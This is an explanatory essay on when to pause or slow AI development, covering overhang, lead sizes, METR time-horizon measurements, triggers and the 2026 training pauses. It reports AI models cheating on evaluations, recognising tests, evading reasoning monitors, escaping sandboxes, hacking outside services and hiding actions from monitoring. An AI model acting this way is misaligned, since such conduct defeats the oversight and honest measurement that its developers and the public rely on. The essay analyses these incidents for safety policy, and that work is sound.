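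AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhang is rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974, for example, the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and strict guidelines replaced it the next year. The rules are still tighter than they were before the halt. A ban also drives away investors and skilled workers, and the industry that supplies the technology loses customers. AI Impacts concludes that AI progress would more likely resume at its old rate, or a slower one, than catch up.

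The evidence is useful but may not apply well to AI. A reader of AI Impacts objected that progress in most technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, whereas progress in AI may be limited by computing power, which keeps getting cheaper during a pause. The land speed record supports this objection, because jet engines kept improving to meet demand from air forces and airlines, regardless of what happened to racing cars. AI chips would similarly keep improving during a training pause if companies still wanted them to run existing models.

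An AI Impacts researcher also gave Christiano preliminary data from their team's comparison of two simple accounts of progress. If progress follows a trend that depends only on the date, a large advance today doesn't affect where the technology will be in ten years, and early delays have no lasting effect. If advances come at random and each builds on the last, a large advance brings every later milestone closer, and early delays last in full. In data on AI and other technologies, large advances didn't seem to change the later rate of progress, which suggests that the carry-over is closer to one than Christiano's figure of one half.

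The researcher warned that the dataset was small and probably incomplete, and that the team had done no rigorous statistics. The data also cover sudden advances rather than pauses. The researcher's best guess was somewhere in between. On this view, the supply of possible advances is limited, so finding one early leaves fewer to find later.

*Cruxes for overhang* likewise argues that catch-up would be partial. Developers learn from each training run, so a very large run goes better if they did a smaller one the year before. AI progress also brings in revenue, talent and data for further progress, and a pause would slow all three. Together with the historical cases, this makes full catch-up unlikely after a broad pause on research. A cap that stops only the biggest training runs leaves much more of this learning and revenue in place, and the historical cases are weaker evidence about its effects.

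### The overhang from a late pause

A pause near human level can also build up an overhang, and when the pause ends, there may be no harmless stage left in which to use it up. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* makes this criticism of Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal. According to Axios, development that might otherwise take a year would take perhaps a decade under Plan A. The plan would hold back software from about 2030, just before AI systems could start improving AI very rapidly, while the world kept adding chips.

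Computing power would be about 100 times as great by 2033 and about 10,000 times as great by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make the final burst of progress about five times as fast. If the agreement broke down in 2033, that burst would be 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast, and a stage that would have lasted a year would take about two weeks. If it broke down in 2040, the burst would be roughly 600 times as fast, and the same stage would take less than a day. A country that broke the agreement could also start using methods the agreement had banned.

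Such a pause could still be worthwhile in terms of time alone. If it lasted three years before breaking down, safety researchers would have gained three late years and lost at most one. But this ignores the danger of having only two weeks to notice and correct mistakes. Forethought points out that the harm also depends on how dangerous the original path was. If AI was already 99% likely to cause extinction, a faster burst could add little to the risk. If the risk was only 10%, and a chip shortage would have prevented a burst, building up so many chips could increase the risk a great deal.

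*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the plan's co-authors, cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously degrading within ten years. The post also warns that starting too early can leave the world worse off, because it may use up political will and the leader's lead while more chips accumulate. It still gives a crude ten-year slowdown a 50% chance of leading to a great future, compared with 20% for no slowdown and 95% for Plan A done well. These are personal estimates, but they show that someone can take overhang very seriously and still prefer a crude slowdown to none.

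Plan A deliberately adds chips so that developers can improve AI by running larger models whose reasoning people can read, instead of inventing efficient designs that are harder to oversee. It would put American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that they could easily be destroyed if the agreement failed. Forethought doubts that either country would actually destroy so much of the economy. It leans towards limiting chips first and letting software improve slowly, because governments could allow more chips later but would struggle to get rid of them if they had allowed too many.

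### Spending the lead

Overhang makes early delay less useful because developers catch up with their old path. A developer that pauses alone has the opposite worry, that it won't catch up and its rivals will pass it. *Cruxes for overhang* notes that both concerns depend on how far developers catch up after a pause. If a company pauses for six months with a carry-over of 0.5, it eventually ends up three months behind where it would have been and loses three months of its lead. If it catches up fully, it keeps its lead but hasn't delayed its own dangerous models. A critic therefore can't claim both that overhang will erase a pause and that the same pause will permanently shorten the company's lead by its full length. The company could still fall behind temporarily, which matters if a rival reaches the dangerous stage during that time.

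An early pause that uses up the lead leaves less for a surgical pause later. Whether this happens depends on the measure.

| Early measure | What builds up unused | Who slows down most |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the size of training runs | Chips, money and methods | Leaders |
| More expensive computing power | Little | Everyone about equally |
| Less sharing of ideas | Little | Developers that are behind |
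| Worldwide limit on new chips | Mostly methods | Everyone, with existing shares of chips roughly fixed |

Of these measures, slowing the spread of ideas best preserves the lead that *Slowing AI* argues for protecting, because followers depend most on other people's discoveries. But it may conflict with safety, since outside researchers also learn from what leading companies publish.

A late agreement can also shrink the US lead. Before Plan A begins, the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China. By 2040 it would have less than twice as much, and everyone could use the same published methods. Forethought worries that if the deal then collapsed, China would be much better placed to win the race than it is today. Waiting until human level to slow down doesn't necessarily preserve the lead, which depends on what the eventual agreement lets each country build.

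### How large the gaps are

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimated the American lead over China at about four to eight months. It estimated that China would take longer than that, about a year, to catch up if American companies halted, because Chinese developers learn a lot from American models and methods. By that estimate, the United States could delay AI on its own for about a year at most without falling behind.

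The American lead over China could also be smaller than it looks. The AI Futures Project says American companies can't yet protect their models from theft by a capable state. If they race to superhuman AI with poor security, China may have the same system soon afterwards. Slowing down to improve security could shrink the lead at first but leave a larger one when it matters most.

The gaps between American companies are probably too small to allow a long pause. In 2026, Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* called the contest between OpenAI and Anthropic too close to call and warned against dismissing Google. OpenAI argued in a memo that it was adding computing power faster than Anthropic, but Futurism reports that it made this claim just after Anthropic had shown off a new model. More chips don't always produce a better model, and OpenAI had an interest in saying it was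 ahead. Either company might be able to pause for a few months at most before the other passed it.

The most capable open models, which anyone can download and modify, come mainly from Chinese developers, so the estimate of four to eight months also roughly measures the gap between closed and open models. If closed developers pause while others keep releasing open models, the open ones may reach the same level within about a year, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

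The AI Futures Project's staff are confident that developers should slow down sharply once AI can fully automate software engineering, which their median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether developers should do so today. Some think it would clearly be good, while others think it would be neutral or only slightly good, partly because an early slowdown adds more time before that milestone than after it.

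Governments could avoid part of this problem with a rule that starts early but slows AI mostly later. The AI Futures Project suggests barring companies from using a model for AI research until nine months after it finishes training. The rule would have little effect while AI contributes little to research, but it would slow companies more as AI takes over more of the work. In the project's modeling, progress under this rule is faster at low levels of capability than under fixed limits on research computing power, and slower at high levels. Auditors would have to decide when a company was using a model for AI research, which the project thinks they could learn to do with practice.

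## Whether the dangerous stage can be recognised in time

A late pause works only if somebody recognises the dangerous stage and stops AI development before it arrives. People who favour waiting expect the danger to be clearest late in development, when researchers will have the dangerous systems, or similar ones, to study. Grace thinks that by the time everyone is confident of the danger, it will be very late to start slowing down. Both could be right, because the evidence may improve as the time to act on it runs out.

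*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* largely avoids the problem of recognising the dangerous stage in time, because Bostrom has the developer build AGI first and pause before deploying it. The developer then only has to recognise what it has already built. Stopping before anyone builds AGI would require predicting its dangers from weaker systems.

Testing the real system in the laboratory may not reveal how dangerous it is either. In Bostrom's model, a system's chance of failing a safety test equals its risk of causing a catastrophe. A system with a 20% risk would pass five tests in a row about 33% of the time, and one with a 10% risk about 59% of the time, so five passes would barely help a developer tell them apart.

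### The cost of reacting slowly

The nonprofit METR, which tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI can complete. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a task's length is the time that people with the right expertise need to complete it. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts. In METR's original chart, which covered 2019 to early 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months. Later estimates put the recent doubling time at about four months.

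If the length doubles every d months, and L months pass between the alarm and the halt, AI will by then complete tasks longer by a factor of

2^(L/d)

If task length doubles every four months, tasks become about 2.8 times as long during a six-month lag and eight times as long during a one-year lag. The table also shows the results for development at half and twice that pace.

| Lag between alarm and halt | Half the pace (doubling every 8 months) | Doubling every 4 months | Twice the pace (doubling every 2 months) |
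|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 12 months | 2.8 | 8 | 64 |
| 24 months | 8 | 64 | 4,096 |

The lag includes the time people need to notice a result, check it, persuade whoever can order a halt, and carry it out. One developer acting alone might do this in weeks. One of Grace's readers expected an international agreement to take about two years, by which time the tasks would be 64 times as long.

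Suppose governments want to stop before AI can complete tasks that take a person a month (about 160 working hours), and the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months. If a halt takes a year to arrange, they have to start when AI can do 20-hour tasks. If it takes two years, they have to start at two and a half hours. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about one working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. On those figures, AI has already passed both thresholds, and within two months it will pass the threshold for a halt that takes six months to arrange, which is about 57 hours.

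The month-long task is only an illustration, since nobody knows how long a task AI must be able to complete before it becomes dangerous.

### What task length says about danger

AI that completes tasks eight times as long isn't necessarily eight times as dangerous. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has steps that each represent the same improvement, unlike the Celsius scale, where each degree is the same rise in temperature. The danger might hardly change as AI goes from one-hour to one-week tasks, then rise sharply before it can complete two-week tasks.

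METR's tasks also differ from real work, and Witkin's *Against the METR graph* draws on METR's own list of the differences. Software can score every task automatically, which leaves little room for judgement. The AI doesn't have to work with or against anyone else, few tasks require it to use a limited resource efficiently, and few penalise a single mistake. Witkin also objects that METR took its human completion times from a very small and biased sample of people. He concludes that the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace most knowledge workers or threaten humanity.

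That goes too far, but the differences matter a lot for loss of control. An AI trying to escape human control would face people, and perhaps other AI systems, trying to stop it, and one mistake might expose it. METR's tasks include almost none of this, so a long time horizon could exaggerate the danger. The 50% success standard could instead understate it, because an attacker whose failures go unnoticed can try again. With a 50% chance each time, at least one of five independent attempts succeeds about 97% of the time.

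Time horizons also measure only what a model can do, not whether it would try to do harm or whether its developer would catch it. In June 2026, METR thought limited ability was still a more important reason than alignment why models were unlikely to escape control, but it expected alignment to matter more as models improved.

The measure is therefore reasonably useful for estimating how much can change during a lag, but it is a poor guide to when a halt should begin.

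### How well the measurements work

METR had trouble measuring time horizons in 2026. In April, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gave METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. If time horizons double every four months, that range covers about 15 months of progress.

Cheating made the problem worse. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. On one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. On another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

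When METR counted cheating as failure, as it normally does, the model's time horizon was about 11 hours (95% interval 5 to 40). Discarding the attempts where it cheated gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. METR regarded none of these figures as robust. The gap between 11 and 270 hours represents about a year and a half of progress, so a trigger based on this number could have gone off far too early or far too late, depending on how cheating was scored.

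METR still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI progress. This was probably sensible, but the same reasoning would be less reliable if progress suddenly departed from the trend, which is when a trigger would matter most.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR staff considered none of the designs useful. But the best recent models reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on this task, while models a year earlier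 were clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish.

### Models that recognise a test

A behavioural test is useful only if the model would behave the same way outside it. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about the test environment. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that another safety group, Apollo Research, found the model far less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, to mention that it was in a test. Counting these mentions can't show whether the newer model was worse at recognising tests or recognised them without writing it down.

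A good result can therefore be hard to interpret. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the targets it has permission to use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, while the GPT-6 Astra model did so in none. OpenAI presents this as better alignment, and it may be. But METR had warned in June that it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

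METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI noticed and reported it. Later models may be less reassuring. According to OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

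Researchers will have more capable systems to study later, but those systems may also be better at recognising when they are being studied, which weakens the claim that the danger will be clearest near the end. Such recognition affects tests of ability less, because a model that solves a hard task has shown that it can, although a model that fails might be holding back.

### Thresholds that set off a response

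Agreeing on a trigger saves time because people argue about what result should start a pause before that result appears. AI developers already use similar thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous abilities, sets two levels, High and Critical, and requires stronger safeguards when a model reaches each one.

Researchers can evidently recognise an ability quickly when they can test it directly. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 1 September it named Astra its first model at that level. In those roughly three and a half weeks, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow by only about 15% if it doubled every four months. OpenAI also tightened its controls before it was certain.

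The ability to speed up AI research is harder to test for. METR judged in June that GPT-5.6 Sol was below OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November. Astra is the first model OpenAI has released at the High level. Reaching a lower level like this gives a warning, but the warning is useful only if people have enough time to respond before a model reaches the next level.

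Anthropic said in its assessment of Claude Opus 5 that the model hadn't crossed the company's threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. In September, METR (2026) examined whether Claude Opus 5.5 would accelerate Anthropic's research that much. Its staff had ten working days of access and used five tasks, and they weren't trying to check whether Anthropic was complying with its own thresholds. Four METR researchers also spent 11 weeks between August and October studying the company from inside. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, as saying that METR's report seems to show the threshold has already been crossed.

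Cotra was giving her own reading of the report and of Anthropic's policy. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the report's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. A threshold defined by words such as "dramatic" leaves room for this kind of dispute when people need to act.

Outsiders also learned of the acceleration late. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, but it published this figure only in November 2026. Researchers can't detect a change of pace until they have several months of data, and some of the evidence came from models that Anthropic hadn't released. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that, apart from one jump, the pace hadn't changed. He adds that METR's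 team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. If a trigger depended on public evidence, much of the lag would therefore pass before anyone raised the alarm.

### Where to set the trigger

If the trigger for stopping AI development is set too low, development will stop too early, when safety researchers have weaker models to work with, and if it is set too high, development will stop too late. The right setting depends on how bad each mistake would be.

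Suppose each month of stopping too early costs E and each month of stopping too late costs L, and let q be the chance that the dangerous stage has arrived by the time the halt takes effect. Putting the halt off by another month saves E if the stage hasn't arrived and costs L if it has. The two balance when

q = E / (E + L)

If slowing AI a month too late is as bad as slowing it a month too early, people should accept a 50% chance of being late. If it is nine times as bad, they should accept only a 10% chance.

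Suppose the best guess is that the dangerous stage is 24 months away, with a normal distribution around that date and a standard deviation of 12 months. The last column allows six months between an alarm and a halt.

| How much worse a month too late is | Acceptable chance of being late | When the halt should take effect | When to raise the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% | In 24 months | In 18 months |
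| 3 times | 25% | In 16 months | In 10 months |
| 9 times | 10% | In 9 months | In 3 months |
| 99 times | 1% | 4 months ago | 10 months ago |

Someone who thinks stopping too late is nine times as bad as stopping too early should therefore stop 15 months before the expected date. If the standard deviation were 3 months instead of 12, the same person could wait until about month 20. Better measurement would let people start the pause almost a year later without increasing the risk of starting too late. Supporters of a late pause have particular reason to want tests that models can't cheat or recognise.

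Acting too late would do more harm than the formula allows for if it led to a permanent loss of control, because extra months can't undo that. Premature alarms also do lasting harm. Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and be less willing to pause when it would help. He also thinks that people who call for a pause may lose credibility if nobody listens and no catastrophe follows.

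Slowing AI in time does not have to depend on choosing one right date. *Pause For Thought* describes David Manheim's proposal, in the 2023 debate, for a regulator that would check each new frontier model for abilities such as hacking computers or spreading copies of itself. The regulator would have many chances to stop development, and stopping too early would hold back only one model. But a model that deceived the regulator would get through, and a sufficiently dangerous one might do harm during the test.

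A gradual slowdown also makes the choice of date less important. If governments halve the pace of development, the tasks AI can complete become 1.7 times as long during a six-month lag, instead of 2.8 times. At a quarter of the pace, they become only 1.3 times as long. Researchers also get more time to interpret each result before the next model arrives. Somebody still has to decide when to slow down further or stop, but a wrong decision does less damage. The AI Futures Project's nine-month rule would automate part of that decision, since it restrains companies more as AI does more of the research.

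### Whether it is already late

By November 2026, some of the people who had thought most about timing believed the late stage had begun. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo as expecting an "intelligence explosion" in 2027, with very rapid progress as AI improves AI. Cotra said that some evidence, taken at face value, implied extreme superintelligence within a year. Christiano, now on OpenAI's board but speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance that, within six months, a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government.

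In 2023 Christiano thought most safety work done then was worth at most a tenth as much as work done closer to a catastrophe. According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, he now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and he wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Someone can therefore believe that time is far more valuable close to the dangerous stage and still want to stop now, because they think that stage is close.

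METR's report on Anthropic is the strongest evidence for this view. Its central estimate is that the pace at which Anthropic improves its models on well-defined tasks has doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with much uncertainty. It saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about such obstacles several times during the study and had little confidence in that conclusion.

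The evidence is hard for anyone else to check, because Anthropic removed most of what METR considered most useful, saying that it could help competitors. METR acknowledges that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement. It also acknowledges that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Automating more of the research could also make the estimate too low.

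AI does much worse at real work than at tests, which is the best reason to think it isn't late yet. In its November update, OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. These tasks are much shorter than the working week that METR's chart suggests agents can handle. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

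Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this gap is growing. He finds that the length of task AI could handle inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or the AI Futures Project's original scenario implied. Epoch AI's results are consistent with this. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

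OpenAI's figures still show fast improvement. In March, its agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks. By October, they completed a higher percentage of tasks twice as long. Agents' performance on real work may be more than a year behind METR's chart and still be improving quickly.

Human-level AI clearly didn't exist in November 2026, since no model could match skilled people at open-ended work. It is much less certain whether it was one step away. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a system that fully automates AI research in 2027 below 50%, but not far below, and warns against plans that work only if it arrives that year. Suppose the chance is 40% and a halt would take a year to arrange. By the formula above, governments should start arranging it now unless being a month too early is more than two thirds as bad as being a month too late. If the chance is only 10%, they should start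 now only if being a month too late is at least nine times as bad as being a month too early.

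## Whether developers and governments would stop at the last stage

Even if people recognise the dangerous stage in time, developers or governments still have to act on it, and the pressures against and for stopping both grow as AI approaches human level. Developers have more revenue to lose, their rivals have more to gain, and governments want the technology for defence. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) that countries have a growing stake in the most capable systems. But accidents, lost jobs and visible danger also make voters, officials and some developers more willing to support stopping.

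Dickens thinks a pause will be harder at human level than now. If he is right, developers will probably weaken their earlier promises as models improve, keep any stops short and exempt whatever earns money, and governments will probably let them. Saving delay for the last stage depends on stops getting longer and broader as the danger becomes clearer, rivals starting to stop together, and some developers stopping before anything goes wrong. Events in 2026 are only a partial test, because AI hadn't reached human level, and the pressures to stop and to continue should both be stronger when it does.

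### The stops of 2026

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately halted research runs in which its frontier models could execute code. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the company used the pause to strengthen its research environments and expand monitoring. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold longer, until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

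In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training again. It had teams of agents try to escape its restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and restarted on 1 October. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company disclosed the restart on 23 October, about three weeks later.

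Anthropic paused some of its riskier training in the summer, after its models broke into outside organisations during security tests. It described this pause in an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had also delayed pretraining for its next generation of models. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model.

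| Developer and date | What stopped | Length | What continued | What came before it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Smaller training runs and customer products | Attack on Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning and outside cybersecurity tests | Several weeks | Other training | Break-ins by its own models |
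| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | Customers' use of released models | Unauthorised internet access |
| Anthropic, November to at least January | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks | Smaller-scale research and product releases | No incident, according to Amodei |

OpenAI also cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers waited only a few weeks longer for a new model.

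These cases show that a leading developer can stop some of its most important work for weeks without waiting for its rivals or for a law. Three of the four training stops followed a security incident. The fourth is better evidence that developers will act on visible danger, because Anthropic says it delayed pretraining to meet a higher standard of security and alignment. But that delay wasn't entirely independent of earlier harm, since Amodei had named the Hugging Face attack in September as one of his two reasons for slowing down.

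No two developers agreed to stop together. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's second pause, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra while Anthropic was delaying pretraining. Neither company waited for the other, but both may have planned these launches long before, so the dates don't prove that either took advantage of the other's pause.

The stops were also much shorter than a late pause would need to be. The best pause in Bostrom's five-year scenario lasts 1.3 years. OpenAI's 11 days is about 2% of that, and six weeks is about 9%.

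*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches essay about Anthropic, cites an October post in which Amodei said the company had held back its finished Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This fits Bostrom's suggestion that company leaders may have more choice over deployment. But Anthropic could keep building its next model in the meantime, so a four-month delay in release may give safety researchers much less extra time than a four-month pause in training.

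### How much time the stops gained

Amodei calls six weeks a substantial delay. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he argues that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic were three months ahead, a six-week delay would halve its lead.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks the delay gains far less time than that. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he reports that dangerous capabilities arrive only two to three days later in the project model's median estimate, a carry-over of about 5% to 7%. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

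The low figure makes sense if a company can improve its methods while it waits. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei acknowledges in his notes that smaller-scale research has continued and will make up some, but by no means all, of the lost time.

If Lifland is right, Anthropic has probably given up only a few days of its lead in reaching dangerous capabilities. It could lose more commercially, because a new base model improves the products the company later builds on it. UA.News cites a Yahoo Finance assessment that a delay beyond January could affect Anthropic's business in the second half of 2027.

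Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety, security and monitoring teams, and more than 100 other employees were in the process of moving. This could matter more than the six weeks, because the extra staff would stay in safety research after pretraining began. Nobody has yet published what those teams achieved with the time.

Anthropic adopted a second measure as an experiment. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make future models more capable, though it can still use the model for alignment and security work. Lifland estimates that if the company kept to this rule while AI took over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks, and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

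Because the rule applies to each new model, it gains more time than the one-time delay to pretraining, even though that delay sounds longer. Amodei wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates this would delay the first of the same two milestones by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months, assuming it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and he doesn't think the proposal is nearly enough.

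Outsiders can't easily check either measure. *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining, and that the company decides when its security is good enough to begin. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work under the 14-day rule. The essay still accepts that there was a delay, because the company disclosed one of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its share offering on 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The disclosure is good evidence that the delay was real, but it doesn't show that the delay made the next model safer.

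### From a pledge to a choice

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. It dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic argued that the risk depends on what every leading developer does. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". In its new policy, quoted by Futurism, the company warned that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

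This is the strongest evidence from 2026 for Dickens's prediction. The commitment was easy to keep while the threshold was far away, and Anthropic gave it up when models were more capable and competition was fiercer. But the company also began holding Mythos back that February. It was no longer obliged to stop, but it could still choose to, and it later did.

Anthropic's behaviour in June was similarly mixed. The Next Web reports that Anthropic filed confidentially for a share offering on 1 June and called for leading developers to slow down together on 5 June, without offering to pause alone. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards, which was briefly the most capable publicly available model.

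By September, Amodei wanted to slow down as well as invest more in safety. One reason he gave in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that a group of agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

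His argument about timing is close to the case for late delay. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models of the time couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive much, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models. He argues that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for alignment.

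Dario Amodei proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators about the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that their governments seek wider international coordination. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that Sam Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Altman also supported outside evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds frontier models, backed the idea as well.

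The agreement has so far done more to improve inspection than to slow progress. METR and Redwood Research reported in October that a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems had found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired all those affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified the repairs. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz credits both companies for admitting evaluators but complains that neither gives them the full employee-like access it promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

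In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also rejects going much further, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes that developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how Amodei would learn he was wrong, or why he would then stop. Dickens raises a similar worry about leaders who have strong reasons to believe continuing is safe. The February policy change makes the worry more reasonable, because the decision now depends more on what the company's leaders believe at the time.

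The fear of authoritarian states also counts only against a pause that those states don't join. Mowshowitz would like Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party took part. The answer would show whether he objects to any such pause or only to a unilateral one.

### Profits and rivals

Anthropic had a lot to lose by stopping. Reuters reported in August, citing an unnamed source, that the company's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company raised $81 billion in its initial public offering on 19 November, the largest on record.

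Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay, so investors didn't seem to mind it. But the company also joined widely followed share indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy, and a broker began recommending the stock. Investors could also have read about the delay in the prospectus a month earlier. Nobody can therefore tell how they would have responded to the delay by itself. The rise is weak evidence that investors like caution, but it counts against the idea that they will punish any restraint.

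A longer stop could do a developer much more commercial harm. Anthropic kept releasing products, including Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, so its delay hadn't yet held back much that it could sell. A developer that stopped for a year while its rivals continued would have to sell an increasingly outdated model. OpenAI says its September pause, which lasted less than two weeks, had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It also complains that it must make major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

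If all the leading developers stopped together, much of this cost would disappear, because they could keep selling their existing models without losing customers to a newer one. They might even save money. UA.News quotes Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, as arguing that a slowdown would suit the companies because each new generation costs so much more than the last, and investors could see more easily how they would make a profit. This weakens Dickens's expectation that developers will resist a pause more as AI becomes more valuable, which applies mainly to a pause by one developer or to a joint pause that its members don't trust.

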